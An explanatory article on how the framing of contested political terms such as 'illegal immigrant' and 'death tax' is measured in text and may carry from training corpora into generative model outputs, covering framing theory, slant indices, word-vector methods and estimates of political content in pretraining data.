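# How the framing of contested political terms in training data shapes what generative models produce

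## Contested terms, frames and how generative models are trained

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a large collection of text or pictures, called its corpus, and produces new text or pictures of the same kind. Language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, and image generators turn written descriptions into pictures. The people who made the material in these corpora disagree about politics, and often about the words used to discuss it. A contested term is a word or phrase whose meaning or suitability is disputed by political sides. Computer scientists, political scientists and economists have each studied parts of the question of whether models repeat rival usages as often as they occur in the corpus, or favour the most common usage or the most extreme one.

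In American usage, "undocumented immigrant" and "illegal immigrant" can refer to exactly the same people, those who live in the United States without legal authorisation. But "illegal" emphasises a breach of the law, to which the obvious response is enforcement, while "undocumented" emphasises missing papers, to which the obvious response is some way of getting them. Neither term commits the speaker to a stance for or against a policy, since a person can say "illegal immigrant" and favour an amnesty. Usage does follow party lines, though. In *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, Djourelova (2023) examined speeches in Congress from 2009 to 2012 that used the word "immigrant". The phrases most typical of Republicans included "illegal immigrant" along with "secure border" and "enforce law", while those most typical of Democrats included "undocumented immigrant" along with "comprehensive immigration",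 a fragment of "comprehensive immigration reform".

### What a frame does

Communication scholars call this framing. Entman (1993) wrote in *Framing* that to frame something is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice, find meaningful or remember. He said that frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a frame need not do all four and many sentences do none of them. His example was the "cold war" frame in American foreign news, which presented certain civil wars as problems, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

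A two-word label can perform several of a frame's functions. Drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, Entman argued that a frame gains great power once it becomes part of a term such as "affirmative action", because a speaker who then avoids the term risks sounding unreliable or not being understood. Frames also work by omission. A news report that uses only the label "illegal immigrant" leaves out the considerations that the rival label would have brought to mind, even though it states nothing false. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers. This caution applies to machines as well as newspapers.

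The dominant frame in a corpus is the one that appears most often with a given term. Entman uses "dominant" differently, to refer to the interpretation that most people are most likely to notice and accept. An extreme frame sits near the edge of the range of opinion, however often it appears. A frame can be both dominant and extreme, as it would be in a corpus of posts from a radical forum.

Political scientists, among them Dennis Chong and James Druckman in a 2007 review of the field, distinguish equivalence framing from emphasis framing. Equivalence framing changes the wording but not the facts. The standard example, which Entman retells, is an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving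 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same options were described in terms of deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain one. Emphasis framing draws attention to different considerations. For example, a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when the question stressed public health.

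Researchers classify the immigration labels differently. Djourelova treats the choice between "undocumented" and "illegal" as equivalence framing, and the choice between "opportunity to become citizen" and "amnesty" as emphasis framing. In *Framing Migration News with LLMs*, Alonso del Barrio, Wen and Gatica-Perez (2026) use a classification in which word choice and labelling is a separate type. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), who test chatbots with "undocumented" and "illegal" in *Framing the Narrative*, warn that such labels are not always strictly equivalent, since each may carry its own description of the people or its own assumptions about them. If two questions contain slightly different information, some of the difference between a model's answers may be a reasonable response to that information.

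### Disputed meanings and disputed labels

"Democracy" is contested in another way, because almost everyone in politics wants to claim the word but they disagree about what it means. The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the classic account of such cases in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which describes concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He argued that these disputes can be genuine, with respectable arguments on every side, even though no argument will settle them.

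Gallie's model was an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points and no judges. Each team bowls in its own style, one relying on speed, another on direction, another on swerve or spin. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters think their side does. They disagree because they weigh the elements of good bowling differently.

From this he drew seven conditions. The concept must (1) be used to credit some valued achievement, which is (2) internally complex and (3) open to rival descriptions that rank its parts differently. The achievement must also be (4) open to unpredictable change. Users must (5) know that others contest their usage, and so use the concept both to attack rival uses and to defend their own. The last two conditions rule out confusion in which people argue because one word covers two separate ideas. The rival uses must (6) descend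 from an exemplar whose authority all sides accept, and (7) competition between them must plausibly sustain or improve the original achievement.

Democracy fits most of these conditions well. Gallie listed three descriptions of it: the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of every citizen to reach political leadership, and continuous participation by citizens at all levels. All three appeal to a long tradition of revolts against inequality, and many movements trace themselves to the French Revolution. Gallie was less sure about the seventh condition and asked whether competition over the word might simply help to "fan the flames of conflict".

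"Death tax" fails the test at the start. The phrase doesn't credit anyone with an achievement, it has no honoured exemplar, and no one competes to claim it. The American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023) notes that Republicans say "death tax" and Democrats say "estate tax". Both terms mean the same levy on the property of people who have died, and the dispute is over what to call it. "Illegal immigrant" is the same kind of case. "Liberation" is harder to classify, because people who roughly agree on what the word means still disagree about whether a particular army's arrival was one.

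Researchers have to look for framing differently depending on whether a term's label or its meaning is disputed. If the label is disputed, a program can count which one the model picks. Counting doesn't work for a disputed meaning because every side uses the same word, so the frame shows only in how the model describes it. For example, a count of the word "democracy" would not show that a model always described it as competitive elections and never mentioned participation.

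### Whether labels change minds

Labels matter more if readers notice them, and the best test so far of whether they do comes from a decision by the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose reports many American newspapers print with little or no change. In April 2013 the AP stopped using "illegal immigrant". The World (2016) reported that the new rule allowed "illegal" only for actions, such as entering a country illegally, not people. Define American, an advocacy group that had petitioned the AP for the change, argued that actions can be illegal but people cannot. The AP described the change as part of an effort to rid its stylebook of labels, but some conservatives saw it as partisan. Nonprofit Quarterly quoted the conservative Media Research Center calling it "politically-correct mumble", and Judicial Watch, another conservative group, complained of a list of taboo phrases.

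Djourelova used the ban as a natural experiment. Some newspapers relied heavily on AP copy and others hardly at all, so the ban changed the language in some counties much more than in others, for reasons that had nothing to do with local opinion. She measured each outlet's reliance by counting its immigration articles that came from the AP, including uncredited copies, which she identified by checking for overlap with the previous day's dispatches. She then compared how opinion changed in counties with more and less exposure, using about 192,000 answers to a large election survey.

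The label nearly disappeared from AP copy. In an earlier version of the work, *Media persuasion through slanted language*, Djourelova (2020) estimated that articles using the phrase fell by 28 per cent in outlets that relied on the AP, relative to others. Opinion also shifted slightly. According to the American Economic Association, where reliance on the AP was one standard deviation higher, support for more border security fell by 0.8 percentage points after the ban, about 2 per cent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Djourelova found a stronger effect among moderates and in places with fewer immigrants.

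Several checks make it likely that the change of words caused the shift in views. The tone and volume of AP immigration coverage stayed much the same apart from the banned phrase. Reliance on Reuters, a rival agency that had not changed its language, showed no such effect. Views on nine other matters, including abortion, gay marriage and taxes, did not change. The border question contained neither label, so its wording cannot explain the shift. However, Djourelova found no detectable change in how people voted.

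AP writers mostly stopped mentioning legal status instead of switching to "undocumented", so the study largely compares a label with no label. Survey experiments that Djourelova collected suggest that this matters. In one, by Rucker and colleagues in 2019, responses to "undocumented immigrants" were about 9 per cent less negative than responses to "illegal immigrants", while responses to plain "immigrants" were about 29 per cent less negative. Two other experiments, which swapped one label for the other, found no effect. Leaving a frame out may affect responses more than replacing it with its rival, and model output that avoids both labels still frames the subject.

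The ban also shows how much the wording in a corpus depends on its dates. In the daily newspapers that Djourelova studied, about 30 per cent of articles mentioning immigrants used "illegal immigrant" before April 2013 and about 16 per cent used it afterwards. Even so, the Pew Research Center's *'Illegal,' 'undocumented,' 'unauthorized'* found that it remained the most common newspaper phrase for these people after several large news organisations had restricted or dropped it. Older and newer newspapers would give a model quite different mixtures of terms to train on.

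### From corpus to output

A language model first goes through pretraining. Software splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers used to calculate those probabilities, so that the actual next token would have received a slightly higher probability. Large models repeat this over trillions of tokens. No one labels "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented immigrant" as contested terms that can refer to the same people, so the model learns about the two phrases only from the text around them. If "illegal" tends to follow text about arrests in the corpus and "undocumented" tends to follow text about students, the model's probabilities will come to reflect that.

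The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example answers and then on preference judgements, in which people or other models pick the better of two answers. The developers' instructions and the raters' tastes influence the model at this stage. A base model that favours "illegal immigrant" could become an assistant that never uses the phrase, without any change to the original corpus.

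The next step is sampling, which produces the text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The procedure can draw at random according to the probabilities, or it can favour the more likely tokens. If it always picks the most likely token, it will produce the more common label every time, even if the model has learned perfectly how often each label is used.

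Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions, many of them taken from web pages. In the common design, called diffusion, software adds random noise to a picture and trains the model to remove it, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the user's prompt. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt affects the result. Through this training, the model learns to associate a contested term with the pictures that caption writers applied it to. A picture of an "immigrant" also has to show details that a sentence can leave out, such as whether the person is at a border fence or in a classroom, so an image nearly always has an emphasis frame.

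Macmillan-Scott and colleagues say that associations in training data and preference-based post-training could each explain why a chatbot's politics shift with the user's wording, but that their study design cannot show which is responsible. The same limitation applies to any study that tests only the finished system.

### Three hypotheses

Suppose a corpus contains many passages about people living in a country without authorisation. Sixty per cent of the passages frame this as lawbreaking and 40 per cent as lacking papers. A researcher gives a model trained on this corpus a prompt that asks for no political perspective, collects 1,000 answers and sorts them by frame.

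If models copy frames in proportion to how often they appear in the training data, about 600 answers will use the lawbreaking frame. Chance alone would change that number by about 30 in either direction.

If models exaggerate the dominant frame, the count will be clearly above 600, perhaps 800 or even all 1,000. This is bias amplification, a larger skew in the outputs than in comparable training data. The prediction depends only on which frame is more common, so if the split were reversed to 40/60, the model should exaggerate the missing-papers frame.

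If models reproduce an extreme frame, the 60/40 split cannot be used to predict their output, because it measures how common the frames are, not how extreme they are. Suppose that 3 in every 100 passages, all in the lawbreaking group, call the migrants invaders. Under proportional copying, about 30 in 1,000 answers would do the same. The extreme-frame hypothesis predicts far more, and the excess would be just as large if those passages belonged to the smaller group.

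A model could also fit none of the three, for instance by splitting its answers evenly or by using the minority frame more often after post-training. Small samples make these patterns hard to tell apart. A model that copied the 60/40 split would still put at least 15 of 20 answers on one side about one time in eight, so that result is only weak evidence of exaggeration.

It is harder to know which split in the training data to compare the outputs with. If the prompt mentions the border patrol, the relevant passages are those that also mention it, and 90 percent of those may use the lawbreaking frame. A model that used that frame in 900 answers out of 1,000 would be matching its data, though it would seem to exaggerate to anyone who knew only the overall split. Researchers who can search the corpus can find the right split and check whether the data and outputs correlate. Those who can retrain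 a model on altered text can also test whether the data cause the outputs. The corpus of a commercial system is usually secret, so an audit of the finished system can show that 900 answers used one frame, but not whether that exaggerates the split in the data.

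## How researchers measure partisan language in text

To find out whether a model exaggerates the skew in its corpus, researchers have to measure the skew in both the corpus and the output. Most of their tools come from studies of newspapers and legislatures. The simplest count how often a writer uses each of two rival labels. Others can detect differences in how two parties use the same word, or in which aspect of an issue an article emphasises.

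### The slant index

Slant is the degree to which a text's wording resembles that of one political side. *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010) measured the slant of 433 American daily newspapers by comparing their language with speeches in Congress. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Party discipline partly explains this difference. A senior Republican staffer described training members to say "death tax" because "estate tax" sounded as if it hit only the wealthy.

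Gentzkow and Shapiro selected their phrases with a program that counted every two-word and three-word phrase by party in the 2005 Congressional Record, the official transcript of Congress, ignoring very common words. The program dropped phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers to be useful, such as the procedural "yield the remainder of my time". For each remaining phrase, it computed Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which is large when two groups' rates of use differ by more than chance would explain. The 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length went into the index. The Republican phrases included "death tax", "illegal aliens" and "war on terror", and the Democratic ones included "private accounts" and "war in Iraq".

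The next step tied each phrase to ideology. As a measure of each member's ideology, Gentzkow and Shapiro took George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. For each phrase they fitted a straight line relating that vote share to how often the member used the phrase. The line has a slope, b, which is positive for phrases typical of members from Republican areas, and an intercept, c. A newspaper's score is then

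slant = Σ b(f − c) / Σ b²

where f is the phrase's share of all the newspaper's uses of the 1,000 phrases, and Σ means adding up over those phrases. The score estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. Other researchers have since used congressional language to score the answers of chatbots.

The index is noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied it to members of Congress, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with how the members' districts had voted. From this they calculated that about 63 per cent of the variation among newspapers is probably noise, so a small difference between two texts may mean nothing. The newspapers' scores had a moderate correlation of 0.40 with readers' own ratings. The scores rank newspapers against one another, but no score represents unbiased reporting.

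A phrase count also gives an article that quotes a senator saying "death tax" the same weight as one that adopts the phrase or uses it sarcastically. When Gentzkow and Shapiro checked a sample of their phrases, they found that 36 per cent of the newspaper hits for "death tax" were in quotations, compared with an average of 10 per cent. Sometimes a phrase reflects a newspaper's subject more than its politics. The Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because it often printed "African American", a phrase that in Congress strongly predicts a liberal speaker. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out of their analysis.

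### How partisan is a word?

The chi-squared statistic is good at finding partisan phrases, but it does not show which party a phrase belongs to or how partisan it is. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared ways of measuring both, using Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000.

Subtracting one party's count of each word from the other's, the obvious method, made "the", "of" and "and" look Republican because Republicans spoke more. Dividing by each party's total fixes this but still favours common words, because a small random variation in the use of "the" is large compared with any difference in a rarer word. Deleting common words does not help much, because it would also remove "her", which has political content in a debate about abortion.

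Ratios have the opposite fault, because rare words produce extreme ratios by chance. The odds that a Republican would use a form of "baby", a seemingly informative word, were 5.4 times those for a Democrat, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

Monroe and colleagues' solution takes account of how much evidence there is for each word. Let r and d be the number of times Republicans and Democrats use a term, and R and D the total number of words from each party. The method adds A imaginary words to each party's total, of which a are the term itself, in proportion to its use in speeches on all topics. These imaginary words, called a prior, pull the estimate towards no difference unless the real counts are large enough to outweigh them. The smoothed log-odds ratio is

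δ = ln((r + a) / (R + A − r − a)) − ln((d + a) / (D + A − d − a))

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √(1/(r + a) + 1/(d + a))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each party speaks 10,000 words about immigration and the prior adds 1,000 to each. Republicans say "illegal" 60 times and Democrats 20 times. The word makes up 0.4 per cent of speech on all topics, so a, its share of the 1,000 added words, is 4. The Republican odds are then 64/10,936 and the Democratic odds 24/10,976. The ratio of these odds is 2.676, and its natural logarithm is 0.98. Dividing that by the standard error, √(1/64 + 1/24) or 0.24, gives a z of about 4.1.

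The table sets this beside two other words with invented counts, taking a as 60 for "the" and 0.5 for "April".

| Word | Republican uses | Democratic uses | Difference | Log-odds ratio | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 620 | 560 | 60 | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| "illegal" | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0.98 | 4.1 |
| "April" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.3 |

The raw difference ranks "the" first, and the log-odds ratio ranks "April" first. The z-score ranks "illegal" first, and it is the only word to pass 1.96, the usual threshold for a difference that chance would rarely produce. In the real abortion speeches, this method replaced words such as "the" and "of" in the Republican top 20 with words such as "infant" and "brutal".

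The z-score measures how certain a difference is, not how big it is. If both parties spoke ten times as much in the same proportions, with the same prior, the log-odds ratio for "illegal" would rise only from 0.98 to 1.09, but z would rise from 4.1 to about 13.5. Log-odds ratios are therefore better for comparing a vast corpus with 1,000 model answers. The z-scores would make the corpus look more skewed just because it is larger.

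The party associated with a word can also change over time. Monroe and colleagues found that "Iraq" had little partisan association in Senate defence speeches before the attacks of 11 September 2001, became a Republican talking point afterwards, and then shifted towards the Democrats as the war's toll rose. In speeches about judges, "vote" also switched parties. Democrats demanded votes on Bill Clinton's nominees while Republicans blocked them, and the parties swapped roles under George W. Bush. A list of partisan words from one year can therefore misclassify text from another, which is a problem when studying a language model's training data because it may cover decades.

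Lists of partisan phrases also work poorly outside the country they were made for. Britain calls its tax on the property of the dead "inheritance tax", so the American labels "estate tax" and "death tax" would reveal little about a British newspaper's politics. In a country with five or six parties, a single left-right scale may not describe the disagreements at all.

### What a phrase refers to and what it suggests

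Counting phrases does not reveal that "death tax" and "estate tax" are the same tax, but word vectors can capture some of this connection. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word or short phrase. Software adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts have similar lists. Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

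The words around a phrase reflect politics as well as subject matter. In *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?*, Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) tried to separate a phrase's denotation (what it refers to) from its connotation (the attitudes and associations it carries). They used congressional speeches from 1981 to 2011 and political articles from 383 news outlets. They used the speaker's party or the outlet's political leaning as a proxy for connotation. For denotation, they used the bill under debate or its policy topic, where they could identify it.

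The system converts each original vector into two new ones, a denotation vector and a connotation vector. Small programs called probes then predict the topic and the party from each new vector. Training rewards the denotation vector when a probe can predict the topic from it but can do no better than chance on the party, and it rewards the connotation vector for the reverse. The two vectors together must also be enough to rebuild the original, which prevents the system from discarding everything except the labels.

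The separation largely worked for strongly partisan words. In the original congressional vectors, on average 35 per cent of such a word's ten nearest neighbours shared its topic and 76 per cent shared its party. In the denotation vectors from the version with topic labels, 53 per cent shared its topic and 59 per cent its party. In the connotation vectors, 7 per cent shared its topic and 98 per cent its party.

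The results were less consistent for individual pairs. With topic labels, the similarity between "estate tax" and "death tax" started at 0.89, then rose by 0.08 in the denotation vectors and fell by 0.84 in the connotation vectors, as intended. But "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens", the pair in the paper's title, became less similar in denotation and more similar in connotation. A version without topic labels, trained on far more speech, moved that pair in the right directions. It made all 13 test pairs less similar in connotation, but only 5 more similar in denotation. On news articles, 10 of 11 pairs moved in the right direction on each measure.

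Webson and colleagues also tested the vectors in a search engine. With the original vectors, 57 per cent of the documents returned for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. The denotation vectors made the results almost perfectly balanced, but they had also lost much of the information about the subject, and the share of relevant documents among the top ten fell from 78 to 37 per cent.

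Party is also a crude proxy for connotation, as Webson and colleagues acknowledge. Members of both parties can use a phrase to convey pity or contempt, and a Democrat who mocks the phrase "death tax" adds a Democratic use of it to the training data.

### One word, two uses

Comparing rival labels doesn't help with words that every side uses, such as "immigration" or "democracy". *Embedding Regression* (Rodriguez, Spirling and Stewart, 2023) presents a method for such words. For each occurrence of a word, the method averages the vectors of the words on either side, then applies a correction to reduce the influence of very common words. The result is a vector for that one use. In the paper's example, a politician's memoir mentions a bill that passed with a large majority and a restaurant bill for wine. The vector for the first use of "bill" lies near "legislation", and the vector for the second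 lies near "dollars".

A regression then estimates how much the average vector differs between groups, such as Republicans and Democrats. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the software shuffles the data 100 times and records how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large.

Rodriguez and colleagues applied this method to speeches in Congress during Barack Obama's presidency. Of the three political words they tested, "immigration" differed most between the parties, ahead of "abortion" and "marriage". Its nearest neighbours included "reform", "overhaul" and "bipartisan" among Democrats, and "enforce", "enforcing" and "laws" among Republicans. Democrats mostly wanted to change the law, while Republicans wanted to apply it. The method can also compare countries. Uses of "empire" in the British and American legislatures diverged around 1950, as American speakers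 came to associate the word with the Soviet Union while British speakers continued to associate it with Britain's colonies.

Rodriguez and colleagues call this a "thin" sense of meaning because it consists only of which words appear near a given word. Irony can distort the results, because a sarcastic speaker may surround a word with the same words an opponent would. The estimates are also biased for rare words, which makes comparisons risky when one group has much less text than another. The software's page on CRAN, a public archive of programs for the statistical language R, describes a later correction for this bias.

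### Frames labelled by people

Nearby words give only hints about a frame, which may run through a whole article. For *The Media Frames Corpus*, Card, Boydstun and colleagues (2015) instead had 19 student annotators read and label thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. The students marked every passage that suggested a frame and chose one primary frame for each article.

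The annotators worked with 15 broad categories:

- economic
- capacity and resources
- morality
- fairness and equality
- legality, constitutionality and jurisprudence
- policy prescription and evaluation
- crime and punishment
- security and defence
- health and safety
- quality of life
- cultural identity
- public opinion
- political considerations
- external regulation and reputation
- other

The categories are general enough for researchers to compare the framing of different issues, but they leave out detail. For example, an article that says immigrants take jobs and one that says they create jobs both count as economic.

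The annotators often disagreed. Card and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For the exact passages that annotators marked, alpha ranged from 0.08 for same-sex marriage to 0.23 for smoking. This is a strict measure because it penalises two people who mark the same frame but start or stop at different words. Agreement on an article's primary frame was much higher and improved with training. But annotators also disagreed about which frame applied. In a Denver Post editorial on immigration, one annotator labelled the opening paragraph as policy prescription and another labelled it as public opinion. Card and colleagues regard such cases as evidence that readers can reasonably interpret the same text differently.

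Stricter instructions can raise agreement between coders. For *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), two coders looked for seven frames in 100 news articles and reached an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.84. But the instructions told them to label only explicit frames and ignore connotations they had to infer. This limits what the method can show about contested terms, because much of the framing in a label such as "illegal immigrant" comes from connotation.

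The corpus has an uneven mix of frames, so a program that always guessed the most common one would score better on it than on a balanced set. Alonso del Barrio and colleagues tested language models on both the original immigration articles and a balanced selection to see how the mix affected agreement with the human labels. The corpus is also American by design, and its category for external reputation covers only the reputation of the United States. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025), which applied a shortened version of the guidelines to Brazilian news, notes that the original drew on a narrow range of countries and issues, and repeats a criticism that categories such as "economic" are too broad.

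### Why slant, stance and frame can differ

Card and colleagues object to studies that treat framing as left against right, or support against opposition. For example, supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage may both present it as a legal question, and two supporters may disagree about whether to present it as a legal or a moral one. Three invented sentences about the same tax show how the measures can give different results.

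| Invented sentence | Slant of the label | Stance on the tax | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The death tax is only fair, so keep it." | Republican | For | Fairness |
| "The estate tax bankrupts family farms and should go." | Democratic | Against | Economic |
| "The estate tax brings in money we need and should stay." | Democratic | For | Economic |

A phrase count would group the two "estate tax" sentences together, although they take opposite stances. A program that detects stance would group the first and third, although they use rival labels and different frames. Similarly, post-training that replaces "death tax" with "estate tax" in a model's output changes the model's slant but not necessarily its stance. When researchers run a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, on a training corpus, the result also depends on whether the classifier learned to detect slant, stance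 or frame.

The slant index also does not measure how extreme a phrase is. A phrase that nearly every Republican in Congress uses will score as strongly Republican, however ordinary it is within the party. Phrases that circulate only on radical forums may never appear in the Congressional Record, in which case the index would not count them.

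## The political text in training corpora and how closely models match it

Most commercial developers keep their training data secret, but a few organisations publish it. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, releases the full training data of its OLMo language models. Researchers can use such data to estimate how much political text a corpus contains, which side that text favours, and whether the models trained on it favour the same side.

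### Which text gets in

Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected by a program that follows links and saves the pages it can open. Articles behind a paywall are therefore mostly missing. Publishers can also refuse to let their content be collected. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, quotes a notice in which the publisher Ringier Axel Springer Polska forbids collecting its content for AI training without its consent. The political effect depends on which outlets charge or refuse, and state media are usually free. If newspapers that avoid "illegal immigrant" close their archives while free sites that use the phrase stay open, the phrase will become more common in new corpora even if no writer has changed their usage.

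Developers then filter what the crawler collected. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined an early and widely used filtered corpus, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. Its makers took the English pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot and applied simple rules, which cut the text from 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. The rules dropped lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page containing a word from a list of obscenities.

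About 51 per cent of the pages in C4 came from servers in the United States. India, which has the second-largest English-speaking population, had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States. A server's location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, but the gap is large enough that American usage must outweigh everyone else's. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92 per cent of C4's pages date from 2011 to 2019, so most of its news comes from the years around and after the AP's 2013 ban on "illegal immigrant".

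The rule against obscenities had political side effects. In a sample of the pages it removed, only 31 per cent fell into largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, law or politics, including legislative debates on same-sex marriage. The rule also removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English, compared with 6 per cent of those in the English typical of white Americans.

The mix of outlets matters too, because outlets differ in the words they use around the same term. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" or "Arab". Across C4, 73.2 per cent of these words were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and 65.7 per cent in those mentioning "Arab", a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera articles.

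Later filters were meant to select text by quality. To build the corpus for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and favoured pages that resembled the first group. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high school newspapers. Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. So did schools in Democratic-leaning counties, though this raw correlation does not separate politics from wealth or urban location. The effects were modest, and the schools' measured characteristics explained only about 14 per cent of the variation in their average scores.

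The filter also scored opinion pieces entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food. But it scored news outlets with poor records for accuracy about the same as those with good ones.

Many developers now use a language model to score each page. The pipeline in *CuraWeb* (2026) rates writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and discards documents that fall short on any of these. This step cut the total from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. A German filter in *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) keeps technical reports, news articles and specialised documentation, and drops generic web prose. Both filters favour professional writing, though neither selects for political views. Professional writers often follow a style guide that specifies which of several rival political labels to use.

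### How much of a corpus is political

*What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, 2025) measured the result of this selection by using language models to analyze random samples from four pretraining corpora and two post-training sets. Two of the corpora, Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3, belong to OLMo 3, with the more selective Dolmino 3 reserved for the last part of pretraining. RefinedWeb was used to train Falcon 2, and the Pile was used to train Pythia, an older family of models. Both post-training sets come from OLMo 3. One contains example answers and the other contains preference judgements.

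The sampling method, reservoir sampling, needs only one pass through a corpus. To draw a sample of N documents, a program keeps the first N. It then keeps each later document, number i, with probability N/i, and each one it keeps replaces a random document in the sample. Every document has the same chance of being in the final sample. Classifying a whole corpus would have been impractical, since 100,000 documents took about 24 hours on one large graphics processor.

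Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If they chose opposite sides, Gemma's label was used. Both models had instructions to consider partisan terms, policy positions, and what the text emphasised or left out. The examples of right-leaning terms included "death tax" and "pro-life", and the left-leaning ones included "estate tax" and "pro-choice". The labels therefore mix slant, stance and framing, and an accountant's document could be labelled left-leaning because it calls the estate tax by its official name.

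About 5.4 per cent of the documents in the pretraining samples leaned left or right, as did 2.5 per cent of those in the post-training samples. Most of the rest had nothing to do with politics. When Ceron and colleagues sorted 30,000 neutral documents by topic, the largest groups were casual conversation, Python programming and arithmetic. Another group, of 658 documents, covered government and elections. Models also learn from neutral documents like these, which can contain contested terms.

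In the pretraining corpora, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. A model that copied these proportions would lean left in about 62 to 72 per cent of its politically engaged answers. In the post-training sets, the ratio was between 4.5 and 6.3 to one, which would raise that share to about 82 to 86 per cent. Some of the post-training text is probably not ordinary partisan argument. Typical words in one common topic include "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", which suggests an assistant politely declining an offensive request.

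The classifier's errors make these ratios less exact than they look. Ceron and colleagues tested it on human-labelled news articles. On its own, Qwen found 51 per cent of the left-leaning articles and 73 per cent of the right-leaning ones, and Gemma found 50 and 68 per cent. Both models labelled most of the left-leaning articles they missed as neutral. The test set had 1.8 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one, but Qwen's labels would have given a ratio of about 1.2, and Gemma's about 1.4. Combining the models catches more partisan text but still misses more on the left than on the right. If the combination makes the same errors on the corpora, the true imbalance is larger than the reported one.

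It may not make the same errors, though. Qwen also put about 10 per cent of the neutral news articles on one side or the other. At that rate, false alarms would exceed the 5.4 per cent of documents the classifier flagged, so its false-alarm rate must be lower on ordinary web pages. No one knows how those false alarms divide between left and right. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) warns that existing classifiers of political leaning tend to perform poorly on kinds of text they were not built for.

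As a second check, Ceron and colleagues matched documents' web addresses to 94 news outlets whose political leaning had been labelled by humans. Of the matched documents, 86 per cent in RefinedWeb, 85 per cent in Dolma 3 and 80 per cent in Dolmino 3 came from left-leaning outlets. This supports the direction of the imbalance but is weak evidence of its size, because 74 of the 94 outlets (79 per cent) leaned left.

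### Stances on eight issues

An overall ratio can hide differences between issues, so Ceron and colleagues also had a language model decide whether each politically engaged document supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. The stance score for an issue is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of documents in support and O the number opposed. It runs from −1, if every document with a position is opposed, to 1, if every one is in support. In the RefinedWeb sample, 234 documents supported restricting migration and 280 opposed it, which gives (234 − 280) / 514, or −0.09. The table shows the counts for RefinedWeb and the Pile, with the scores worked out from them.

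| Policy | RefinedWeb: for / against | Score | The Pile: for / against | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | 839 / 217 | 0.59 | 1,061 / 313 | 0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil rights, gender equality) | 2,044 / 641 | 0.52 | 2,697 / 887 | 0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 / 310 | 0.36 | 971 / 447 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 475 / 307 | 0.21 | 792 / 559 | 0.17 |
| Restricting migration | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | 459 / 533 | −0.07 |
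| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | 1,140 / 1,568 | −0.16 |
| Spending restraint | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | 378 / 1,046 | −0.47 |
| Free markets | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | 611 / 1,680 | −0.47 |

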